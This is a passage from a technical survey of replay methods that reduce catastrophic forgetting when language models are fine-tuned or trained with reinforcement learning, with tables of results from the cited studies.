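2. Draw 50 stored images at random.
3. Compute the loss on each stored image under the current weights and under the trial weights.
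4. Pick the 10 images whose loss rises most.
5. Discard the trial weights, and update the current weights on the new and chosen images together.

In one test, a small network learned ten classes of images, two at a time. With 100 stored images per class, final accuracy was 41.3% with random replay and 47.6% with this rule. With 20 per class, which leaves fewer images to choose from, the gain shrank to 2.3 points, and forgetting was about the same under both rules.

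A very large pool causes a different problem. If the model has forgotten 1% of the pool, a random set of 50 candidates has a 60% chance of containing no forgotten examples. The rule then ranks examples that hardly need replay. Jin and Ren suggest this is why the method only slightly outperformed random replay in their language models. Scoring more candidates would help, but each one requires two forward passes.

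### Forecasting what the model will forget

Forecasting which examples a model will forget avoids running the language model on every candidate. Jin and Ren studied models whose errors are corrected one at a time. These corrections can cause unrelated errors. After they corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a question about public relations, the model no longer recognised two questions about losing weight quickly as duplicates.

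To train a forecaster of forgetting, researchers corrected each error in a set separately and recorded which of 3,600 old examples the model then got wrong. The simplest forecaster counts how often the model forgot each old example and flags those whose count exceeds a threshold. The best one trains a separate encoder to represent the new and old examples as vectors. It takes their inner product, adds a term for how often the model forgot the old example, and converts the sum to a probability.

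They then corrected a sequence of errors, replaying the same number of old examples under every rule. The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers lost by the end. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights.

| How they chose replay examples | BART0, 400M | FLAN-T5, 780M | FLAN-T5, 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5, 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Random | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
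| Trial update | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Past forgetting count | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Learned forecast | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Examples actually forgotten | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The learned forecast's results came close to those in the last row, which require running the updated model on the entire pool. Results on separate validation examples followed the same trends, so the model did not just memorise the replayed items. The simple count also beat random replay in every column. A third forecaster, which predicts how changes in the model's output scores transfer from one example to another, worked on BART0 but did worse than the count on FLAN-T5.

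These were small models, and each update corrected a single error. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, moved to ordinary fine-tuning and pools of up to about 140,000 documents. They fine-tuned a model on many tasks separately and recorded *z<sub>ij</sub>*, the rise in loss on old document *j* after training on task *i*. They then approximated the whole table as

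$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk}$$

With *r* = 1, each task has a damage score and each document has a fragility score, and the estimated rise in loss is their product. A task with a damage score of 2 would raise the loss by 0.10 on a document with a fragility of 0.05. In the OLMo models, *r* = 1 explained more than half of the variation, and *r* = 3 explained at least 69%. Newer and more capable model families had less regular patterns.

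For a new task, the program measures forgetting on only 30 old documents and uses results from earlier tasks to predict forgetting on the rest. It then replays documents with high predicted forgetting more often. In the offline version, the 30 measurements come from a complete fine-tuning run without replay, which doubles the amount of training. The online version replays random documents for the first 10% of the run, takes the measurements, and uses the predictions from then on.

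Replaying examples chosen with the offline forecasts significantly reduced the loss on old documents that the model never replayed, compared with random replay. The online forecasts did so in three of the set-ups. Selecting by the trial-update signal, medium perplexity or gradient similarity gave no improvement over random replay. But neither kind of forecast produced a statistically significant gain on downstream benchmarks.

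The table must be built first, which for OLMo-7B took 85 fine-tuning runs and about 12 million document evaluations. The paper's cost comparison leaves out this work. A developer who updates the same model many times could reuse the table, but that much computation would be hard to justify for a single update.

### Task similarity and varied instructions

Similarity seems an obvious way to predict which data needs replay. In *InsCL*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that a model forgets old tasks more readily when they differ from the new one. They represent each task by the embeddings of its instructions and compare tasks using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. They then replay each old task in proportion to its distance from the new one. For example, if three old tasks at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 share 600 replay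 examples, they get 100, 200 and 300.

Within a task, the method favours instructions with many rare features. GPT-4 labels each instruction with tags describing its intent, and the score is

$$\text{InsInfo} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{N}{f_t}$$

where *N* is the number of stored instructions, *T* is the number of tags on this one and *f<sub>t</sub>* is how many instructions carry tag *t*. Among 1,000 instructions, a tag that appears on 10 adds 4.6 to the score, and one that appears on 500 adds only 0.7.

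Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on 16 groups of tasks in sequence, in three different orders. They scored each old task as a percentage of the score of a model trained on that task alone, and averaged these percentages over all the stages.

| Selection rule | Average score on old tasks |
|---|---|
| No replay | 80.8 |
| Random | 92.0 |
| Random, with amounts set by distance | 93.3 |
| Random, favouring informative instructions | 93.5 |
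| Both (InsCL) | 93.7 |
| Examples chosen by clustering the data | 83.9 |
| Examples under the instruction least like the new task | 86.2 |

The full method beat random replay by 1.7 points, while the last two rules fell six to eight points behind. The clustering rule selected near-duplicates because examples with long instructions and short inputs had almost identical embeddings. The last rule takes one instruction from each old task and replays only examples that use it, so its coverage is probably too narrow. InsCL depends on clear instructions, since vague ones would distort the distances and the tags.

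Later work by Jin and Ren gives reason to doubt that similarity predicts forgetting. They found almost no correlation (less than 0.1 in either direction) between forgetting and four measures of similarity, including overlap in wording and agreement between gradients. They measured forgetting of individual documents, so similarity may still help predict forgetting of whole tasks.

### Spacing out the reviews

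Flashcard programs schedule each card separately. One well-known algorithm, SuperMemo-2, lengthens the wait before a card's next review each time the learner remembers it, and restarts the schedule when the learner forgets. *When to Review* (2026) uses this algorithm to schedule replay during continued pretraining, with a recall score derived from the model's perplexity on each example. In tests on questions about Wikipedia and code, the method recovered old knowledge that training without replay had lost. At the larger of two model sizes, it also preserved scores on broad benchmarks that fell under uniform replay.

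The definition of recall matters here for the same reason as in the four-example table. With a score based on raw perplexity, the product listing would always count as a recall failure and would keep being replayed. Comparing each example's loss with its own earlier loss would avoid this.

### Replay on Demand

The method that Thede and colleagues call Replay on Demand decides which examples to replay, when, and how many, using a single ranking. It needs two frozen reference models. One is the pretrained model, θ<sub>0</sub>. The other, θ<sub>A</sub>, is a specialist that the developer makes by training a copy of the pretrained model on the new text alone until its loss on that text stops improving. If ℓ is the average loss per token and θ<sub>t</sub> the current model, the score of an example *x* is

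$$\rho(x)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\theta_t}(x)-\ell_{\theta_0}(x) & \text{for old text}\\[2pt] \ell_{\theta_t}(x)-\ell_{\theta_A}(x) & \text{for new text}\end{cases}$$

The score measures how much the model has forgotten in the case of old text, and how much it still has to learn in the case of new text. The program computes the reference losses once and stores them. At each step it draws 2,048 candidate sequences, about half old and half new, scores them with the current model, and trains on the 1,024 highest-scoring ones.

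At the start, every old example scores zero because the current model is still the pretrained model, so new text fills almost the whole batch. As the model learns, the scores of new text fall and those of forgotten text rise, so replay fills more of the batch. Nobody sets a replay fraction, but weighting the two scores equally is still a choice about how much forgetting to accept.

Thede and colleagues tested Replay on Demand on legal and German text with Nemotron-12B and two Qwen3.5 models. They compared it with fixed replay shares of 10%, 20% and 50% for legal text and 17%, 32% and 65% for German. Every run in the table trained on about 12 billion tokens. The table shows the tested fixed share closest to Replay on Demand's average share, except for Nemotron-12B on German. Replay on Demand averaged 24% there, about midway between 17% and 32%, and the table shows 32%.

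| Model and new text | Method | Replay share | Loss on new text | Rise in general loss | Fall in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-12B, legal | Fixed | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| | On demand | 21% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| Nemotron-12B, German | Fixed | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 0.049 |
| | On demand | 24% | 1.788 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, German | Fixed | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
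| | On demand | 16% | 1.790 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, German | Fixed | 17% | 1.863 | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| | On demand | 18% | 1.859 | 0.028 | 0.107 |

Replay on Demand had the lower loss on both new and general text in all four comparisons, though most of the differences are small. For Nemotron-12B on legal text, general loss rose 43% less than with a fixed 10% replay share, which is the result the paper highlights, and 13% less than with a fixed 20% share. Each run used a single random seed, and the team warns against reading much into small differences.

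With this method, the Qwen models' task scores fell further than with a similar fixed share of replay, and the gap was widest in reasoning and mathematics. As Thede and colleagues point out, the method can detect forgetting only if the forgetting raises the loss on the replay data, and it cannot protect abilities that the replay data doesn't cover. The Qwen models replayed Nemotron's data as a substitute for their own, and a model can lower its loss on such text by learning its style, which can hide damage elsewhere. The team suggests scoring old text by the KL divergence from the pretrained model's predictions instead, since any change from those predictions would raise it, but did not test this.

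In an ablation with the replay share fixed, picking the old examples whose loss had risen most did about as well as picking at random. Most of the improvement appeared only when old and new text competed for the same slots. The timing and amount of replay therefore seem to matter more than which examples are replayed.

The ranking did change how much replay came from each source of old text. With Nemotron-12B on German, it sampled the most fragile sources at up to 2.1 times their share of the pool, and well-remembered sources, such as mathematics textbooks, at less than their share.

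### Which gains survive at equal compute

Most of these experiments hold the number of replayed or trained examples constant and don't count the computation used to choose them. A developer could instead use that computation for a longer run with random replay.

A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so a step with the trial-update rule takes about three times as much computation as a step with random replay. Aljundi and colleagues also ran random replay with five updates per incoming batch, which takes even more computation. It reached 42.4% accuracy, while their rule reached 47.6% with one update per batch. Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the rule's gain on small image classifiers. There is no comparable result for language models, where the rule barely improved on random replay even without accounting for its extra computation.

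If the table of past forgetting already exists, the online forecasts add almost no computation to a run, so their improvement in loss holds up after accounting for compute. InsCL's 1.7-point gain does too, since embedding and tagging instructions takes little computation compared with training, but the evidence comes from one 7B model.

For Replay on Demand, scoring 2,048 candidates to train on 1,024 raises the cost of each step by about two thirds. Training the specialist brings the total to roughly 2.7 times that of one fixed-share run, or nearly as much as trying three fixed shares. Thede and colleagues ran fixed shares for about twice as many tokens, which is cheaper than that total:

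| German text | Loss on new text | Rise in general loss | Fall in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-12B, 65% replay, twice the tokens | 1.808 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Nemotron-12B, on demand | 1.788 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 65% replay, twice the tokens | 1.813 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, on demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 0.061 |

The longer runs forgot less, but Replay on Demand learned German slightly better, so neither is clearly better overall. A smaller specialist can save compute, since the 9B Qwen model did about as well with a 4B specialist as with a 9B one.

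Batches chosen for one model can also train another. When models with 30 and 35 billion parameters trained on batches chosen with smaller models, their general loss was lower than with a fixed 32% share, but their task scores were slightly worse. These larger models activate only about 3 billion parameters per token, so choosing the batches with a dense 4B or 12B model may not save computation.

Random sampling remains the sensible default for a single run. One refinement that takes little compute is to run a short pilot without replay, measure how much the loss rises on each source of old data, and sample more from the sources where it rises most. Sampling stays random within each source, and every source keeps a minimum share. The uneven damage across sources supports this approach, but it still needs to be compared with plain random replay.

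## Generating replay data when the original is unavailable

Most developers who release a language model's weights keep its training data private. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can replay public data that resembles the original, or have the model generate replay data. Public data is easy to obtain, but its distribution differs from the one the model learned. The model's own samples match that distribution more closely, but they include the model's mistakes and take computation to generate.

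### LAMOL

Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, trained one language model both to perform a series of tasks and to write practice examples of the earlier ones. They used the smallest GPT-2 and put every task into the form of a context, a question and an answer. Before each new task, the method works as follows:

1. Give the current model a special token that marks the start of a generated example. The model writes a context, a question and an answer, picking each token from its 20 most probable candidates.
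2. Discard examples that don't have exactly one answer marker (0.5% to 1% of them).
3. Continue until the generated examples equal a chosen share of the new dataset, such as 20%.
4. Train on the new and generated examples together. One loss covers answering the question. A second, with a coefficient of 0.25, covers writing the whole example, so that the model can generate examples of this task later.

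The table gives average scores after the last task. The five tasks included question answering, database queries and restaurant booking. In these runs, each task had its own start token.

| Replay data, as a share of the new dataset | Three small tasks, six orders | Five tasks, largest first | Five tasks, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| Generated, 5% | 76.0 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
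| Generated, 20% | 79.5 | 74.3 | 76.9 |
| Real, 5% | 79.4 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Real, 20% | 81.0 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| All tasks at once | 81.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Generated examples prevented most of the forgetting. The same amount of real data did better in every column, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. Sun and colleagues also say that 5% real data beat 20% generated data, which is true only in the middle column, by 0.2 points.

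The separate start tokens prevent old tasks from fading out. Suppose every dataset has 1,000 examples and the model generates 200 before each new task, using one start token for all of them. Before the second task, all 200 come from the first. Before the third, the model writes examples in roughly the proportions it last trained on, so only about 33 come from the first task, and before the fourth only about 6. With separate tokens, the developer can request equal numbers. *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022) writes the number for each old task as

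$$\frac{\gamma}{t-1}\,|D_t|$$

where γ is the chosen share, *t* is the number of the new task and |*D<sub>t</sub>*| is the size of its dataset. The model sometimes ignored the token, though. The token for movie reviews, for example, could produce a question about a television actor's age.

### Self-Synthesized Rehearsal

LAMOL trains a model to generate examples from the start, which is no help to someone who downloads a finished chat model. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, replaced the special training with prompting. Their method has three steps:

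1. **Generate.** Show the base model two examples of an old task and have it write another. Reordering the examples and sampling repeatedly gives variety. The base model does this step because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.
2. **Refine.** Keep the generated question, discard its answer, and have the latest fine-tuned model write a new one. This model has learned the old task, so its answers are more reliable.
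3. **Select.** Group the results into 20 clusters and keep the examples nearest the centres.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a sequence of tasks with 2,000 examples each and kept 200 generated examples per old task. They report ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

| Replay data | Five tasks, three orders | Ten tasks |
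|---|---|---|
| None | 19.03 | 17.33 |
| Real, 1% of each old task | 49.67 | 60.64 |
| Real, 10% | 50.32 | 61.49 |
| Generated | 52.16 | 63.23 |
| All tasks at once | 53.05 | 64.69 |

Here generated data beat real data, the reverse of the LAMOL result. The generated answers seem to be the reason, since real questions with answers rewritten by the latest model also beat fully real examples. Skipping the refinement step made the generated data clearly worse. Clustering mattered much less, since random selection did about as well.

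The method still needs some old data or something similar. The prompts drew on 1% of each task's training set, or 20 examples. New examples of the same task, questions without answers, and a different base model all worked about as well, so a developer who knows what the old tasks were can write a few demonstrations by hand. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) takes a similar approach to a broader problem, reconstructing a general instruction dataset from the model and mixing it with the new domain data.

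General abilities recovered less fully than performance on the old tasks. Alpaca 7B scored 41.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, before training on five new tasks. Afterwards, it scored 34.1 without replay, 37.1 with generated replay and 36.9 with 1% real data.

### Sampling without a prompt

Marek and colleagues also removed the demonstrations. A base model can generate text resembling its pretraining data when given only the token that begins every document. An instruction-tuned model may be poor at writing user prompts, because its training usually computes the loss only on the assistant's replies. A developer can't easily collect prompts that represent everything in the pretraining data either.

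Llama 3.2 1B Instruct still wrote pretraining-like text when given only the beginning-of-sequence token, without the chat template. Its samples included the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The procedure is to freeze a copy of the model before the new training, sample from it at temperature 1 up to a fixed length, and use the samples as replay data. In a smaller test with a 205-million-parameter base model trained on mathematical text, such samples worked as well as the real pretraining data.

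### Why training on the model's own samples holds it in place

Let π<sub>0</sub> be the frozen old model and π<sub>θ</sub> the model in training. With the old model in place of the distribution of pretraining text, the forward KL formula given earlier for PPO-ptx becomes, for whole texts *x*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}[\log\pi_0(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}[\log\pi_\theta(x)]$$

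Only the second term changes during training, and with its minus sign it is the next-token loss on text that the old model wrote. This loss and the KL divergence from the old model therefore have the same gradient on average, so ordinary next-token training on the old model's samples minimizes that divergence.

This holds only if the samples come from the old model's unaltered probabilities. Suppose the model continues a sentence one way 90% of the time and another way 10%. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, giving 98.8% and 1.2%. Next-token replay on those samples would train the model towards the altered probabilities and away from its old behaviour. LAMOL samples only from the 20 most likely tokens, which has a similar effect on rare words.

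The old model can also supply more than a sample. At each position it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the same divergence is a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where *x*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text before position *t*. Using these full distributions makes the gradient less noisy. Take an invented case in which the old model continues "The sky is" with *blue* 70% of the time, *grey* 20% and *clear* 10%, and the new model still does exactly the same. There is nothing to correct. For next-token loss, the gradient on each word's score is the new model's probability, minus 1 if that word was the sampled one:

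| Sampled word | Gradient on *blue* | Gradient on *grey* | Gradient on *clear* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *blue* (70% of samples) | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| *grey* (20%) | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| *clear* (10%) | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Weighted average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on tokens sampled from the old model gives the right gradient on average, but each individual sample still changes the model. With the full distribution, the gradient is the new probability minus the old one, which is zero whenever the two models match. Larger replay batches average out the next-token noise, so full distributions should help most when batches are small.

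The same arithmetic shows how substitute data can move a model away from its old predictions. Suppose that in some public text the phrase continues with *blue* 30% of the time, *grey* 60% and *clear* 10%. For an unchanged model, the average next-token gradient is then +0.4 on *blue* and −0.4 on *grey*. A KL loss on the same text still gives a zero gradient, because only the opening words come from the text and the target comes from the old model.

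The KL loss needs the old model's distributions. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing them for 3 million replay tokens would take nearly 800 gigabytes. Keeping the old model in memory and running it on each replay batch is usually more practical.

### The Verilog experiment

Marek and colleagues compared the options by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog code with written descriptions. They used Olmo 3's pretraining data as a substitute for Llama's, since Olmo 3 is an open model. They measured learning by next-token accuracy on held-out Verilog, and forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

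- **KL loss, either source:** Forgetting almost disappeared, and the substitute text did as well as the model's own samples.
- **Next-token loss, substitute text:** The model forgot more than it did without any replay.
- **Next-token loss, the model's own samples:** Results were worse than with the KL loss, which the team attributes to noisier gradients in small batches.

According to the team, the second result occurs because next-token training on Olmo's data forces the model to learn yet another distribution, as in the example of the sky. A developer who replays public text should therefore try a KL loss first. But next-token replay of substitute text can still help. When Thede and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on German, replaying Nvidia's data at a 32% share reduced the fall in task scores by almost two thirds. Their run was much longer than the team's and used a larger model, and scores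 fell a lot without replay.

The Verilog experiment used one small model and one new subject, and the paper reports the results only in a chart. All three tests for forgetting are multiple choice, and later work suggests that such tests may miss most of the damage to a chat model.

### Replaying answers to instructions

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters new facts from biomedical articles and engineering documents. Without replay, accuracy on four tests that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points. Accuracy on MMLU, where the option to which the model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer, fell by 0.4 points. The new training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything briefly. For example, when asked to write a letter entirely in lower case urging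 a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that contained a capital.

They address this by having the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training begins, covering instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Each training step then uses 32 new examples and 32 of these saved conversations, with a replay coefficient of 0.25. They tested the alternatives with the same coefficient and ratio. The last column is the average decline over the five tests, counting any gain as zero.

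| Replay data | Replay loss | Average decline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 |
| The new training answers | KL | 20.6 |
| Samples from the beginning-of-sequence token | KL | 9.2 |
| General instructions with the dataset's answers | Next-token | 7.5 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers | Next-token | 3.1 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers | KL | 2.4 |

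The KL loss made little difference once the replay data was good, which qualifies the Verilog result. The noise in next-token gradients may have mattered less with 32 replayed answers in every batch. Replacing the model's own answers with the dataset's answers to the same instructions had a larger effect, more than doubling the decline. Results from Self-Synthesized Rehearsal and *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* also favour the model's own answers.

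Samples generated without a prompt removed two thirds of the decline but left a loss of 14 points on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. These samples are not in the chat format, so they exercise the model's habits as an assistant only indirectly. The comparison somewhat favours instructions, because Shi and colleagues did not reproduce Marek and colleagues' full method. A base model has no such habits to lose, so sampling without a prompt remains the natural choice there.

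*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes using similar data to adapt Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Nemotron's post-training data is public, so the mix included 15,000 original conversations as well as about 10,000 new samples from the model. The samples include answers with and without written-out reasoning, to preserve the model's ability to switch between the two. Drayson puts the on-policy share at 22% of examples, which matches the dataset sizes only if that share includes the original conversations. The new samples alone make up about 9%.

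Jupiter-N kept its score in school mathematics (94.0% against 93.6%) and improved slightly on IFEval. There is no matching run without replay, and the training changed only a small set of added weights at a low learning rate, which may have prevented much of the forgetting even without replay.

### Choosing which tasks to rehearse

Prompted replay requires a list of abilities to protect, and no list covers everything a model can do. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether rehearsing a few tasks protects others. They prompted a frozen copy of the model with descriptions of four tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and BoolQ) and had it write questions and answers for each. They then measured forgetting on four tests that were not used in the replay.

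When Qwen3-4B learned C-STANCE, a classification task, its average accuracy on the four unseen tests fell by 4.3 points without replay. Rehearsing a single task reduced the fall only to 4.0 points. When the model rehearsed all four, average accuracy rose by 1.1 points with generated data and 0.9 with real data. Accuracy on the new task rose by nearly 28 points in every case.

Another experiment kept the number of training examples constant. Qwen3-4B trained on 256 examples from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the replay runs replaced 59 of them with replay examples. The researchers supplied the old questions and two correct demonstrations for each, and the model wrote only the answers.

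| Replay data | MedQA gain (points) | Correct answers lost, unseen tests | Worst change on an unseen test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.17 | 5.74% | −1.56 |
| Real answers | +0.98 | 3.82% | −0.88 |
| The model's own answers | +0.49 | 3.52% | −0.68 |

The third column gives the share of initially correct answers that were wrong after training. Generated replay reduced this loss the most but also cut the MedQA gain by more than half. With 512 test questions and two seeds, the gain was about 2.5 extra correct answers per run with generated replay and 6 without it, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Some of the difference could come from the generated replay runs having 59 fewer medical examples.

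The models were only moderately useful for choosing which old tasks to rehearse. When the 4B model was told about the new task and asked to pick two of the four old ones, it kept 95.7% of its correct answers on the unseen tests, compared with 92.9% for a random pair. The 0.6B and 1.7B models did no better than random choice.

In a separate pilot run, the 1.7B model proposed additional tasks itself. Its MedQA accuracy fell by 4.5 points, and its accuracy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 78% to 20%. Part of the SVAMP drop came from the output format, because answers without a readable final number rose from 92 to 303 out of 512. The pilot had no matching run without the proposed tasks, so it doesn't show whether they caused the drops, and for now people should write the task list.

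### Rewriting the new training answers

The same idea can apply to the new data. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the model restate each new training answer in its own words. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs. It requires no old data:

1. Show the original model the new instruction and its reference answer, and ask it to write its own response using that answer as a guide.
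2. Check the response where possible. For a mathematics problem, the final result must match the reference.
3. Train on the rewritten answer if it passes and on the original if it doesn't.

Like on-policy data, the rewritten answers require smaller changes to the model. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K:

| Measure | Before | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
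|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 29.4% | 31.9% | 34.4% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 99.8% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| The same, with an attack added to the request | 88.9% | 54.8% | 65.6% |
| Wins against an older model's answers (AlpacaEval) | 66.0% | 23.4% | 66.7% |

Rewriting fully preserved general helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, but recovered less than a third of the lost safety. It did better with Dolly, a general instruction dataset. There, the share of safe responses under attack fell to 26.5% with the original answers but only to 72.7% with rewritten ones. The safety scores are approximate because they come from keyword matching.

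A 2026 method by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, generates the training responses during the run. The model in training writes a response, and a copy that has also seen a demonstration acts as the teacher. Shi and colleagues included both versions in their tests of learning new facts:

| Method | New facts gained (points) | Average decline (points) |
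|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Answers rewritten before training | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Replay of the model's answers to instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Both kinds of self-distillation reduced forgetting by half or more, but the models learned fewer facts. A model can restate a solution to a problem it can almost solve more easily than a fact it has never seen, which may be why the method looked better in the 2024 experiments. A developer can also use both rewriting and replay, since rewriting changes the new data and replay adds old behaviour.

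### What generated data miss

The most obvious gap in generated replay data is rare knowledge. Basque makes up 0.035% of one large web crawl. If a model's samples matched that crawl, 1,000 samples would have a 70% chance of containing no Basque, and 10,000 would contain about three or four Basque documents. Individual facts are rarer still. Sampling at a low temperature or from only the most likely tokens makes rare subjects appear even less often, and each round of generation can shrink their share further, as in LAMOL with a single start token. None of the experiments above measured the loss of rare facts directly. If a rare subject matters, training on public text about it with a KL loss is probably better than relying on the model's samples to include it.

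Samples from a model can't restore what it has already forgotten, so developers should generate and save them before the first new stage of training, or keep the original weights. To preserve abilities learned in later stages, they need new samples from the model at the end of each stage.

Generated data also carry errors forward. If the old model gives a wrong date for a battle, replay trains the new model to keep giving it. Format checks don't catch such mistakes. One generated passage that Sun and colleagues list as normal has the Gaddafi family moving to Egypt in 1856. Huang and colleagues warn that generated examples may also contain unsafe content. Checking answers against a reference or a calculator helps where one exists. Removing mistakes means the replay loss no longer matches the KL divergence from the old model, but a developer doing this has no reason to want that match.

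Finally, samples contain only the behaviour that their prompts elicit. A model that can refuse harmful requests, call tools or reason at length will seldom do so in text generated without a prompt. General instructions can also miss some of these abilities. The 9,600 that Shi and colleagues used had no category for harmful requests, and none of their five tests measured refusals. To protect refusals, a developer has to include harmful requests among the replay prompts, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and check that the old model handled both correctly.

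## Mixing general and domain data across reinforcement learning stages

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program typically gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program checks mathematics by comparing the answer with a known correct one, and checks code by running tests. A run can last thousands of steps and cover only a few such subjects, so the model gets no practice in conversation or translation during that time.

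A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without the value function. The model writes a group of *G* responses to each prompt *x*, and GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group. Leaving out PPO's clipping and the averaging over tokens, the advantage of response *y<sub>i</sub>* and the gradient for the prompt are

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

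As in PPO, a positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

### How replay enters the gradient

A developer can keep the prompts and checkers from an earlier stage and have the current model answer the prompts again, so that the old prompts contribute the same kind of gradient as the new ones. While the model still solves an old problem every time, all its rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. Once the model starts to fail, the rewards differ and the update favours the correct responses. This form of replay can't restore an ability that has disappeared, because a group of responses to the same prompt also produces no gradient when none of them is correct.

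Alternatively, the developer can store old responses and train on them with a supervised loss. This adds γ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) for each stored response, as PPO-ptx does for pretraining text. Kimi K2 does this with an auxiliary loss on selected high-quality samples. The model can learn from a stored response even if it can no longer produce anything similar, and the task doesn't need a checker. But, like other next-token replay, this loss keeps pulling the model towards the stored wording even when the model still has the ability.

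General tasks can also have their own rewards, usually from a reward model that scores conversation. These rewards go through the same formula, where dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in score, which may be noise, into a full-sized update. For example, if four responses score 0.70, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as for two wrong and two correct solutions to a mathematics problem.

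### A batch split between mathematics, code and chat

A domain's share of the prompts can differ greatly from its share of the update. The invented batch below has 128 prompts with 16 responses each, the size that Yang, Liu and colleagues used for several training stages of an Nvidia reasoning model (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026). A checker marks the mathematics and code answers right or wrong, and a reward model gives the chat responses graded scores that are never all equal.

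| | Mathematics | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the batch | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| All 16 responses correct | 38 | 8 | – |
| All 16 responses wrong | 6 | 16 | – |
| Prompts with a gradient | 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Intended share | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of prompts with a gradient | 33% | 13% | 53% |

The developer intended chat to make up a quarter of the batch, but more than half of the prompts that change the model are chat prompts, and code has only half its intended share. These proportions also shift during training, because the number of mathematics problems that the model solves on every attempt grows.

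As in SFT, response length also affects the mix if the training code averages the loss over all tokens in the batch. With average lengths of 6,094 tokens for mathematics, 7,436 for code and 1,420 for chat, the shares of tokens with a gradient are 54%, 26% and 20%, which are close to the intended split only by coincidence.

If the model solves a prompt with probability *q*, the chance that a group has no gradient is

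$$q^{G}+(1-q)^{G}$$

With 16 responses per prompt, a problem the model solves 95% of the time gives no gradient in 44% of groups, and one it solves 99% of the time gives none in 85%. Replaying old prompts therefore corrects a small decline slowly. When one response in 16 does fail, its advantage is −3.87, while each correct response gets +0.26.

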